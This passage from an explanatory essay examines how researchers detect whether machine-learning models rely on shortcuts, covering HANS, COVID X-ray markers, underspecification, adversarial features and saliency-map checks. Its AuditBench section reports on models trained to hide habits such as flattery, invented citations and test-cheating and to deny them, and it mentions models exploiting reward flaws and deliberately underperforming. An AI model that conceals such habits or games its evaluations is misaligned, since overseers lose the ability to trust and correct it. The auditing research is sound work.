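Formal proofs work in the same way. A program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Such work has historically taken experts years. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years.

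Programmers can rely on a proof without trusting the model that wrote it, but they do have to trust the checker and read carefully what the proof establishes. Suppose a proof shows that a program cannot crash with a memory error, but only for inputs up to a certain size. The checker cannot determine whether that is the guarantee users need. A valid proof of the wrong property would be like the pneumonia models' high accuracy, which measured something other than what mattered for triage.

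In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Eamon Duede (2023) makes a similar point about science, using an old distinction between discovering an idea and justifying it. In one of his cases, mathematicians trained a network to predict one property of a knot from others. They looked at which inputs mattered most to its predictions, used these to guess at a relationship, and eventually proved a theorem. The network's opacity does not weaken the theorem, because the proof justifies it. Knowing which inputs mattered still helped the mathematicians find the theorem.

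Few decisions about patients, borrowers or prisoners come with anything like a proof. A doctor can check a kidney patient's blood tests, but cannot know how long the patient will live after a transplant until it is too late to choose differently. So the justification for Tom's place in the queue still depends partly on predictions that people have to take on trust.

### When it matters what moved the decision

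Liability under anti-discrimination law often depends on what motivated the decision-maker. Under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, for example, an employer can be liable if race was a motivating factor in a decision, even if other factors also contributed. Babic and Cohen illustrate why a good reason may not be enough with the example of a judge who gives black defendants harsher sentences and always cites their lack of remorse. That could be a legitimate ground, but the judge never cites it against white defendants. Each sentence looks justified on its own, and the racism becomes visible only over many cases.

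Babic and colleagues can reply that a justification may have to cover the process over time as well as single outcomes. In one of their examples, doctors treat the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak, then discover that black patients are four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment. This need not undermine the policy if the white patients are sicker, but it may if doctors are failing to recognize illness in black patients. Patterns also matter in American employment law. Under a rule of thumb that Vredenburgh cites from 1979 guidance, hiring members of one group at less than about 80 percent of the rate for the most successful group is evidence of discrimination. The employer must then justify the practice.

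Babic and colleagues also make an exception for bribery. They accept that it would matter if an appeal court learned that the trial judge had taken a bribe, however good the judge's stated reasons were. They call such exceptions extreme, but the reason a bribe matters applies more widely. A bribed judge might have ruled the same way on a much weaker case, so the good reasons in the written opinion can't be used to predict the judge's next decision.

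Babic and Cohen had made this point themselves, using the example of two pilots flying one behind the other. Suppose the leader slows down because of thick cloud, but tells the follower that the gap between them had grown too large. Either would be a good reason to slow down. But the follower will not expect the leader to slow down the next time they reach thick cloud, and they may crash. Babic and Cohen concluded in 2023 that people should demand the real reasons from algorithms, since interpretable models can supply them. The 2026 paper still favours simple models where they are practical, but treats the motivating reasons of complex models as inaccessible. It accepts that people ask about one another's motives to decide whom to trust in future, but replies that machines have no readily discernible motivations and "are only useful or not useful".

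That reply is too hasty. The newsgroup classifier had no motivations either, but people who learned that it relied on the word "Posting" could predict that it would do badly on web pages.

Reviewing many decisions for patterns is also a poor substitute for explaining the model when a bad reason seldom applies. Suppose a black box contained the penalty for red sports cars, and 50 of 10,000 patients drove one. If 40 percent of patients normally received a kidney within a year, about 20 of those drivers would receive one without the penalty and about 18 with it. Chance typically moves that number by three or four, so a review of the year's outcomes would probably miss the penalty. The hospital could still give each driver who didn't receive a kidney a good reason why somebody else came first.

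## Can better accuracy tests replace knowledge of a model's reasons?

A hospital that suspected its model of penalizing patients for having a red sports car could check in a minute by entering the same patient with and without the car. Defenders of reliability think such tests make explanations unnecessary. They argue that a bad reason matters only if it causes errors, and people can test for errors. Defenders of right reasons reply that nobody would run this test without first suspecting the car, so people have to know the model's reasons to know what to test.

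Both sides agree that a feature does no harm to accuracy if it never causes an error in any conditions the model will meet, whatever experts think of it. Computational reliabilists also accept that a high held-out score is not enough. The two sides disagree on the practical question of whether testers can find shortcuts without explanations, and the best evidence is how researchers have found them so far.

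### Shortcuts that researchers guessed

In natural language inference, a model takes two sentences and predicts whether the first entails the second, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models followed a crude rule of answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. In MNLI, a standard training set of about 393,000 sentence pairs, they had found 2,158 examples that fitted the rule and only 261 that contradicted it.

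To test their guess, they built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. The rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", though it contains every word of that sentence. HANS also covers two narrower rules, which apply when the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first or a complete grammatical unit within it.

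McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI. One was BERT, then among the best language models, which scored 84 percent on MNLI's own test. All four were nearly always right when the rules gave the right answer, but when the rules gave the wrong one, most scores were below 10 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Online workers got 76 percent right overall and did about equally well in both cases, so the difficulty of the sentences alone doesn't explain the models' low scores.

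The researchers formed a suspicion from the training data and from how the models process sentences, then wrote a test without using an explanation of any model. This is good evidence that testers don't have to know a model's reason beforehand, though these researchers did need an idea of what it might be.

Retraining on MNLI plus 30,000 examples like those in HANS greatly raised most models' scores on HANS, and BERT did no worse on MNLI. But the added examples could also cause new errors. When they included passive sentences that did not entail the second sentence, but none that did, BERT got every case of entailment from a passive sentence wrong, probably because it had learned that a passive sentence means "no entailment".

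Later language models do better on HANS, though unevenly. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, put eight solved examples from MNLI in the prompt. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, also tested models without examples. The table averages their results over the three rules.

| Models | Accuracy when the rules are right | Accuracy when the rules mislead |
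|---|---|---|
| Four models from 2019 | Nearly 100% | Mostly under 10% |
| GPT-4, eight examples (Mueller and colleagues) | 97% | 64% |
| GPT-4, no examples (Yuan and colleagues) | 96% | 85% |
| Llama 2 13B, no examples (Yuan and colleagues) | 98% | 16% |

Asking a model to reason in writing did not reliably help. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, it lowered GPT-4's score on the misleading cases from 64 to 58 percent and the score of one version of GPT-3 from 82 to 2 percent. Yuan and colleagues found that written reasoning helped GPT-4 with one of the narrower rules and hurt its performance with the other.

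Some models trained specifically for language inference have almost solved the word-overlap part of HANS. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) gives a score of 98.5 percent for one of them. Small general models can still fail, as Gemma 3 1B did in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), where it scored 52.3 percent on HANS, barely better than chance. Larger models do very well on a related task, judging whether an argument is valid regardless of whether its conclusion is believable. Six of the 14 models in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) scored above 95 percent. The strongest current models probably make few of the mistakes HANS was built to catch. But HANS has been public since 2019, so a new model's high score may partly reflect training on its sentences.

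Software can now do some of the work of guessing which shortcuts a model might use. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model read unlabelled training examples and propose surface patterns, each written as a short program that checks for it. Their system kept the patterns that were associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then edited each pattern out of a text without changing the correct answer, and the researchers measured how much the classifier's prediction changed. On MNLI, the system rediscovered the word-overlap shortcut and another in which words such as "never" signal a contradiction. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, while RoBERTa, a similar model, relied on six. On sentiment classification, the system found patterns in the data, but the models relied on none of them.

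This greatly reduces the work people must do to guess the shortcuts. But for years researchers had been writing about the main shortcuts it found in MNLI, and the language model that proposed them was probably trained on text describing them. The method also needs patterns that a short program can check, so it suits text better than photographs.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Testers also have to decide whether a result applies to one trained model or to every model trained the same way. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 100 BERT models on MNLI that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Their held-out accuracy ranged only from 83.4 to 84.4 percent, but their scores on HANS varied much more. A model's rank on MNLI barely predicted its rank on HANS (the rank correlation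 was 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. They found the same problem in other fields:

- **Pronouns.** They trained 100 models to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and all scored between 96.0 and 96.5 percent. Some relied much more than others on stereotypes about which jobs men and women do.
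- **Photographs.** The accuracy of 50 image classifiers had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones.
- **Eye scans.** Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test.

Choosing models by held-out accuracy favours those that use a shortcut like the asthma rule. In an underspecified problem, however, some of the most accurate models may not use the shortcut. This supports the case for testing, because a stress test, which checks a model on inputs designed to expose a particular weakness, can identify those models without losing accuracy.

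A good test result applies only to the trained model that produced it, so a developer who retrains the model has to test it again. One of the reliabilists' indicators, a method's past success, is also weaker evidence because the same method can produce both good and bad models. D'Amour and colleagues also found that scores on different stress tests were mostly weakly related, so passing one is little evidence that a model will pass another. An explanation, like a test result, applies only to one trained model, since a retrained model may have different reasons.

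### What a test at another hospital can miss

A tester who doesn't suspect a particular shortcut can try the model on data from another source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee did this with networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020). Like the developers of several published systems, they took positive and negative images from different sources. The 408 positive images came mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and the 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources would therefore predict the diagnosis perfectly.

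The networks did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the first collection, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. DeGrave and colleagues checked other possible causes, but performance did not improve when they used simpler models or when they counted as positive only the Spanish patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

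The external test showed that something was wrong but didn't identify the problem. To find it, the researchers used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the edges of the image, arrows added to it, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers also trained a network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative, and it changed both the lungs and the markers.

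The researchers then tested these suggestions by swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved in the direction they expected, and the effect was significantly larger than when they swapped random patches of the same size. This test needed no new diagnoses, because changing a marker should not affect whether a patient has COVID-19.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a good external score can be misleading. Their networks relied on how patients were positioned, which differed between positive and negative images in both collections. A shortcut like this raises both the internal and external scores. They conclude that hospitals should require explanations before using such models. Their evidence supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that external tests need to be combined with some way of finding out what a model relies on. Even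 without a saliency map, someone who knew how the data had been collected might have thought of swapping the markers.

### Shortcuts that explanations found

The case for explanations is strongest for models trained without labels. In unsupervised learning, a network learns to represent its inputs so that, for example, similar images have similar representations. Other developers then build classifiers on these representations, and any shortcut the network has learned can pass into all of the classifiers.

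In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues named the problem after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was responding to the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer without seeing a face.

Kauffmann and colleagues built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a medical image network, using X-rays from two of the sources that DeGrave and colleagues used. Its accuracy was 88.6 percent, with the two classes counted equally. It classified every image from the American hospital correctly, but among the images from papers and websites it wrongly flagged 40 percent of the patients without COVID-19. An analysis of PubMedCLIP suggested that it treated pairs of positive X-rays as similar because of writing on the images.

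A tester could have found the high error rate by breaking the results down by source. But the explanation did not require knowing where the images came from or having already built a classifier. This helps the developer of a widely used network, who cannot test every product that others will build on it.

Their factory example would be harder to guess. A simple program looked for defects by comparing each product's photograph with photographs of sound products. An explanation showed that it responded to very fine detail across the image as well as to the defects. The researchers therefore switched to software for shrinking the photographs that smooths away such detail, which most people would consider an improvement. The program then missed 26 percent of defective products, up from 4 percent.

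Here the explanation came first and led to the test, as it did when LIME revealed that the newsgroup classifier was using the word "Posting". The test was still necessary because an image can show that a method responds to fine detail without showing how much harm losing that detail would do.

### When nobody has thought of the shortcut

Random testing can easily miss a rare failure that a targeted test would find. Suppose a shortcut misleads a model on one input in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 inputs has a 90 percent chance of containing no such case. A tester would need about 30,000 inputs to have a 95 percent chance of including even one, and it would then look like any other mistake. Once someone suspects which feature the model is using as a shortcut, a few dozen inputs edited to change that feature may be enough to confirm the suspicion.

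Targeted tests are therefore enough for shortcuts that somebody has thought of, if the tester can tell what the answer should be, but they offer little protection against shortcuts nobody has thought of. Testers can get ideas about what to test from explanations, but also from odd behaviour and, as the word-overlap case shows, from training data.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built CHIVE, a system that automatically searches for odd behaviour in language models. It runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, 30 times each. An investigating model then reads the answers, flags something unexpected and tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt to find the cause. In one case, 26 of 30 answers from the model Gemma 3 27B gave the range of a random number in a line of code as 2 to 9 when it was 2 to 11. When the investigating model renamed the code's two inputs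 from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, so Gemma had been relying on the names instead of the arithmetic.

Nobody had to suspect the names beforehand, and an investigation costs only a dollar or two. But the search starts with an answer that looks wrong or strange, so it finds nothing to investigate if a shortcut gives the right answer on every prompt in the sample, as the hospital markers did on the held-out X-rays.

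What counts as strange also depends on what the tester measures. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes a language model that learned through trial and reward when to search the web and when to run code. The researchers planted a meaningless tag in some of the factual questions used for training. When they later added the tag to maths problems, the model's unnecessary searches rose by 39.2 and 19.9 points on two sets of problems. A tester who scored only the final answers could miss this, because a needless search can still end in a correct answer. A similar cue for running code, planted in the maths training data, had almost no effect, so a model does not always learn a shortcut that is present in its data.

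### Testers with and without explanations

A direct comparison could settle much of the dispute. Researchers would plant shortcuts in some models, leave others clean, and give them all to testers who did not know which were which. Every tester could run the models on any input, and half would also get explanations. The researchers would then compare how many shortcuts each group found and how many clean models it wrongly flagged. The shortcuts should include some that nobody would guess, because feature attribution methods have done badly at revealing shortcuts that people did not already suspect.

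Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations, and not to admit it. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of its ten final guesses about the habit was right.

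| What the tester could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation plus many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Conversation plus many simulated user messages | 53.2% |

The tools that read or changed the models' internal activity did worse than these. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confessing. Sparse autoencoders helped the tester discover a bias against AI regulation in one group of models in 8 of 16 attempts, up from 1, but two methods that only varied the prompts succeeded in 15. In other cases the tester failed to use relevant internal evidence. For models that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder picked out features related to the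 format of such tests, but the tester kept asking general questions about puzzles.

This favours generating more varied tests over looking inside the model, at least with present tools. The advantage may be smaller for ordinary shortcuts, because the best method worked mainly on models that had learned their habit from documents describing it. When asked to continue plain text, such a model may reproduce those documents. An X-ray classifier that relies on side markers has no description of the habit to reproduce. AuditBench also had no clean models, so it could not measure false positives.

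Karvonen and colleagues tested whether explanations help predict behaviour that nobody had planted. Each predictor was a strong language model that saw a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and had to say whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use one of three tools that describe a model's internal activity, but none of the tools improved the predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but one tool's descriptions stated the causal link between them in only 0.6 percent of the cases where it existed. The researchers did not let the predictors change the model's internal activity, so the result does not count against methods that do, such as the one that removed gender from the profession classifier.

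Human testers have had mixed results in similar contests. Sheshadri and colleagues cite one in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden aim of exploiting flaws in its reward. In another, running the models without seeing inside them was not enough for teams to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

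## What makes a reason the right one

Whether a model relies on a feature and whether it should are separate questions. Ross and colleagues count a model as right for the right reasons only if its rules generalize well and match what experts know. The two tests usually give the same result, because experts have tried out much of their knowledge on new cases, but a rule can pass one and fail the other.

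| | Experts would accept the rule | Experts would not accept it |
|---|---|---|
| **It works on new cases** | A network reads handwritten digits from their strokes | A classifier sorts photographs by patterns too faint for people to see |
| **It fails on new cases** | A skin cancer classifier judges moles by their appearance, but learned mostly from white skin | A network reads digits from a grey square in the corner |

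The skin cancer classifier bases its predictions on moles, as dermatologists do, and outperformed them in its developers' tests, but it is unreliable on darker skin. A dermatologist who saw a heat map centred on the mole would find nothing wrong with the classifier's reasons, so expert approval doesn't guarantee that a rule will generalize. Rules that work but look wrong are harder to judge.

### Patterns that people cannot see

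An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that people notice no difference, yet a classifier gets it wrong. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced these errors to real patterns in the data that classifiers use and people cannot see. Researchers had tended to treat the errors as aberrations.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature f as any function that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning it tends to point to the correct class. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an opponent makes the most damaging small change to each image. A useful feature that the opponent can cancel or reverse is non-robust.

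A feature can be highly predictive yet invisible to people. Suppose each of 10,000 pixels is 0.02 units brighter than average in photographs of cats and 0.02 units darker in photographs of dogs, but also varies at random by about 1 unit. A single pixel is almost no help in telling them apart. But the random variation in the average of all 10,000 is only about 0.01, so the average identifies the animal 98 percent of the time. Darkening every pixel of a cat photograph by 0.04 units, far too little to notice, would make a classifier that uses the average call it a dog.

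To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered a photograph of, say, a dog until an ordinary classifier called it a cat, and then relabelled it "cat". They did this to a whole training set, trained a new classifier on it, and tested that classifier on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. In one version, they chose the new labels at random. In the other, they gave every image of a class the same wrong label, so a classifier that learned to recognize dogs by their visible shape would misclassify them in the test.

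| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with consistently wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10 percent. The invisible patterns evidently carry a lot of information. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on these patterns, nobody can expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

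But the test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs, so the experiment does not show that the patterns would still work with a different camera. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) give a reason to doubt that they would in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They made sets of images that contained only robust or only non-robust features, and trained networks on them by four methods, three of which do not use labels. On CIFAR-10, under the least favourable method, the networks trained on robust features kept 79 percent of the accuracy of networks trained on natural images, and those trained on non-robust features kept 31 percent. On a harder dataset the figures were 67 and 13 percent. Li and colleagues call the non-robust features shortcuts tied to one way of training. That may go too far, since a pattern that some methods fail to learn can still predict the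 label.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes faint patterns that accompany meaningful ones from those that are artefacts of the dataset. For trust, this difference matters more than whether people can see the pattern. The fine texture of fur will probably also appear in photographs from another camera, but traces of file compression may not.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

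Experts sometimes reject a rule only because they have not learned it yet. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, taught itself chess without human games and plays far better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program for ideas that do not appear in human play and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

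They found the ideas in four steps:

1. They collected positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves.
2. In each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with weaker lines it had considered. They looked for a direction v in the network's activations, using as few nonzero numbers as possible, such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step. Here z⁺ stands for the activations along the chosen line and z⁻ for those along a weaker one.
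3. They kept an idea only if a much earlier version of AlphaZero did not know it and could learn it from examples. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
4. They removed another 27.1 percent of the remainder because activations from human games could represent them as well as activations from AlphaZero's games.

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles that illustrated three or four of these ideas, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then solved new puzzles on the same ideas. Nobody told them what the ideas were. The four players' scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 percent. Of the 13 ideas, results improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

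In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn advance by Black, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advance weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up its queen, worth 9 points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, together worth 6, and still stand better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

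Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had no comparison group and counted a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, and the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Still, it shows the weakness of using current expert opinion as a test, because these experts would have rejected some good moves before the lesson and found them afterwards. Chess also makes such lessons unusually safe, since players can test an idea by playing it. Other ideas may be harder to teach. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) detected human concepts such as control of the centre in the early layers of a grandmaster-level network with up to 85 percent accuracy. In the deeper layers that drive its best play, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent.

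### Four standards applied to one feature

Agreement with experts is one of at least four standards for a good reason. These standards can lead to different judgments about a feature that predicts an outcome without causing it, such as the fact that a worried doctor ordered a medical test.

Deep Patient, a network that predicts dozens of diseases from hospital records, did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the fact that a patient has had the test reveals little. For other diseases, the network may be learning partly from doctors' decisions about whom to test.

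| Standard | A feature is a good reason if | The worried doctor's test |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | Experts think it bears on the question | Doubtful, because it reflects a colleague's suspicion and is not itself a sign of disease |
| Stability | It predicts equally well wherever people will use the model | Good only while doctors order tests for the same reasons |
| Causal connection | It helps to bring about the outcome | Bad, because ordering a test does not make anyone ill |
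| Permissibility | People may properly use it for this decision | Usually good, unless doctors take some groups' symptoms less seriously |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and doctors order a test for it for 80 of them and for 90 of the 900 others. A patient with a test order then has a 47 percent chance of having the disease. If the hospital starts testing everyone, that chance falls to 10 percent, and a model that still uses a test order as a sign of disease will flag every patient.

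An advantage of the causal standard is that it rules out this feature before a policy change makes accuracy drop. Taken literally, though, it would also rule out fever and shadows on an X-ray, because these are effects of a disease, not causes. For diagnosis it makes more sense to ask how the disease and the feature are connected. Disease leads to symptoms, symptoms to worry, and worry to a test order. A hospital can break the last link by changing its testing policy, but pneumonia would still cast a shadow on an X-ray. For treatment the literal standard is the right one, because changing a feature that doesn't cause the disease, such as the test order, would not cure it.

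Permissibility is a different kind of standard, because stronger evidence that a feature predicts or causes an outcome does not make it permissible to use. Even if race predicted loan defaults in every region and year, and even if it were part of the cause because discrimination kept people's incomes down, American law would still forbid a lender to use it.

### Weak evidence about the world

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the obstacle to understanding the world through a model is often "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about, rather than the model's complexity.

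Sullivan starts with a simple model. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if more than 70 percent of its neighbours were of the other kind. The coins ended up segregated. This showed that mild preferences could divide a city, but not that they had divided any real one. To show that, researchers needed evidence about how people choose where to live, which they could not have got by studying the coins more closely.

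Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are equally opaque. Doctors have extensive evidence connecting the appearance of moles to melanoma, so the skin cancer classifier can help them understand which moles are dangerous and why they should remove them. There is less evidence behind Deep Patient's patterns, and the least behind those of a network that guessed from dating-site photographs whether people were gay, with an AUC of 0.91 for men when it had five pictures of each. The developers took this result as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

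The comparison gives good reason to think that inspecting a network's inner workings cannot replace evidence about the world. The network's reasons still matter, because critics had to know that it used grooming before they could see where the link failed. Sullivan accepts this, and thinks heat maps can show that a model relies on a proxy such as snow. In later work, Sullivan writes that what matters is the higher-level features a model relies on, rather than its inner details.

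Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, replies that learned models already have a link to the world, because developers fit them to data about it. People usually lack knowledge of the causal mechanism behind a pattern the model has found. This better describes the worried doctor's test, where the records leave no doubt that test orders and disease go together but don't show why.

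### Having good grounds and using them

The idea that a correct answer can rest on the wrong reasons is older than machine learning. Suppose a detective has found a suspect's fingerprints on a safe, but believes the suspect is guilty only because of the suspect's accent. The detective has good grounds for the belief but does not base it on them. Philosophers call the connection between a belief and the grounds on which someone holds it the basing relation, and many explain it as a kind of causation. Similarly, an X-ray may plainly show pneumonia while a network's answer depends on a marker in the corner.

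Moral philosophers also distinguish between doing the right thing and deserving credit for it. In Kant's example, a shopkeeper gives correct change only because a good reputation is profitable. Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), and Julia Markovits, in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010), hold that an action has moral worth if the reasons that moved the person are the ones that make the action right. In the terms of the debate about justification, the person's motivating reasons must match the normative ones.

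Arpaly's best-known case is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that helping him is wrong. On Arpaly's reading, Huck responds to Jim's humanity, which is the right reason to help, but cannot recognize it as the right reason. If that is possible, a model's inability to state or endorse its reasons does not show that they are bad.

The comparison with ethics has a limit. Markovits describes a man who risks his life to rescue strangers but would have left them if his dog had needed rescuing at the same time. Markovits thinks the man still deserves full credit for the rescue, but someone deciding whether to rely on him next time would want to know about the dog. People who ask for a model's reasons are nearly always deciding whether to rely on it, so for them a good reason has to keep working.

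### Reasons or only causes

A sceptic may object that a network has no reasons at all, only numbers that cause other numbers. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, offer a way to treat some of those numbers as reasons for a belief. They run a network on a sample of inputs and list how active one neuron is on each. Starting from equal probabilities, they multiply the probability of each input by e raised to the neuron's activation, and rescale so that the total is 1. The neuron's strength as a reason for a claim A is

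D = ½ log (odds of A afterwards / odds of A before)

Suppose the sample has four images, two of which show a 3. If a neuron's activation is 1 on the 3s and −1 on the others, the odds that an image shows a 3 rise from 1 to about 7.4, and D is 1. A negative D means the neuron counts against the claim. One neuron can support several claims to different degrees.

To check that these reasons affect what a network does, Hornischer and Leitgeb changed them. In a network that reads digits, they took the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against the correct digit and pushed their activations the other way. The network then changed its answer every time for every digit except 1. Changing the answer to a specific digit was harder and worked about 60 percent of the time for most digits. In a small language model, changing ten positions in the last layer reversed about 98 percent of its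 correct judgements of whether a film review was positive.

So the neurons are causes of the output, and people can measure how strongly they favour one answer over another. This lets us ask what an answer rests on without deciding whether networks have beliefs. But the theory does not separate good reasons from bad ones. In images where a grey square encodes the digit, a neuron that responds to the square could be a very strong reason for the correct digit. Hornischer and Leitgeb's test of correctness is whether inputs that look similar inside the network have the same label. A network that relied on the square could also pass that test on any images with the same squares.

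### Choosing a standard for a particular use

The right standard depends on what people will do with the prediction and how soon they can discover a mistake. A hospital that forecasts next week's demand for beds can let its model use test orders, because it only needs the relationship between orders and demand to stay stable, and it can compare each forecast with the week's admissions. If the same hospital uses the model to decide whom to test, the model's advice will change the pattern of orders it learned from, so the hospital needs to know how test orders are causally connected to the outcome being predicted.

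Agreement with experts is most useful when outcomes take years to appear or a mistake is irreversible, because other evidence may not arrive in time. It would be a poor requirement for a system meant to find signs of disease that doctors have missed. If such a system relies on a feature that surprises doctors, that is a reason to run a trial, as long as patients are safe in the meantime.

The stakes affect how much evidence any of these standards requires. Sullivan argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that when mistakes would do more harm, people should demand both stronger outside validation of a model and more transparency about how it works. Whether a reason is permissible has to be decided separately, before the model is built if possible. For example, a lender who has barred the use of race must still decide whether to allow postcodes that stand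 in for it.

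## Are the reported reasons the model's own?

A lender that has ruled out postcodes still has to find out whether its model uses them. The same difficulty arises with any standard for a good reason, because people can apply the standard only to the reason stated in an explanation, and the prediction may rest on a different one. These explanations come from feature attributions, studies of a network's internal circuits and, for language models, the reasoning the model writes. Researchers have found convincing but wrong explanations from all three sources.

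### Heat maps of untrained networks

If a heat map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took a network that recognizes objects in photographs and replaced its parameters with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting from the output. At each stage they compared the new heat maps with the originals. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95 percent of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. If a heat map of a CT scan looks the same whether the network learned from real diagnoses or random ones, it cannot explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

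Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which highlights the regions that drive a network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed. It traces an output back through the network, discarding negative signals, and its pictures stayed almost the same however many layers were random. Integrated gradients had mixed results. This method adds up the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the total by the input. The signs of its scores soon bore no relation to the originals, but the bird in the photograph was still visible in the map.

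The bird remains visible because the gradient is multiplied by the pixel values. In an image of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel has the value 0, so its score is 0 whatever the network does. The remaining scores trace the digit even if the gradient is pure noise. Convolutional networks also tend to produce outlines because they apply the same small filters everywhere, so pixels in a uniform area get the same score and pixels at an edge get different ones. Adebayo and colleagues found that an edge detector, an image-processing tool that involves no model, makes pictures strikingly similar to some heat maps. People expect a network to use the bird's outline, so they readily accept such a picture as an explanation.

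*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the result depends on the images. The researchers made images that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that decided the label, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. The original test may therefore have underrated guided backpropagation, since almost any map of a photograph with one object will outline that object. For the same reason, a map that outlines the only object in a photograph is very weak evidence about the network.

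Passing the test is also weak evidence. Plain gradients pass it, but they would miss the shortcut in the earlier example, where a network escaped the right-reasons penalty.

### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

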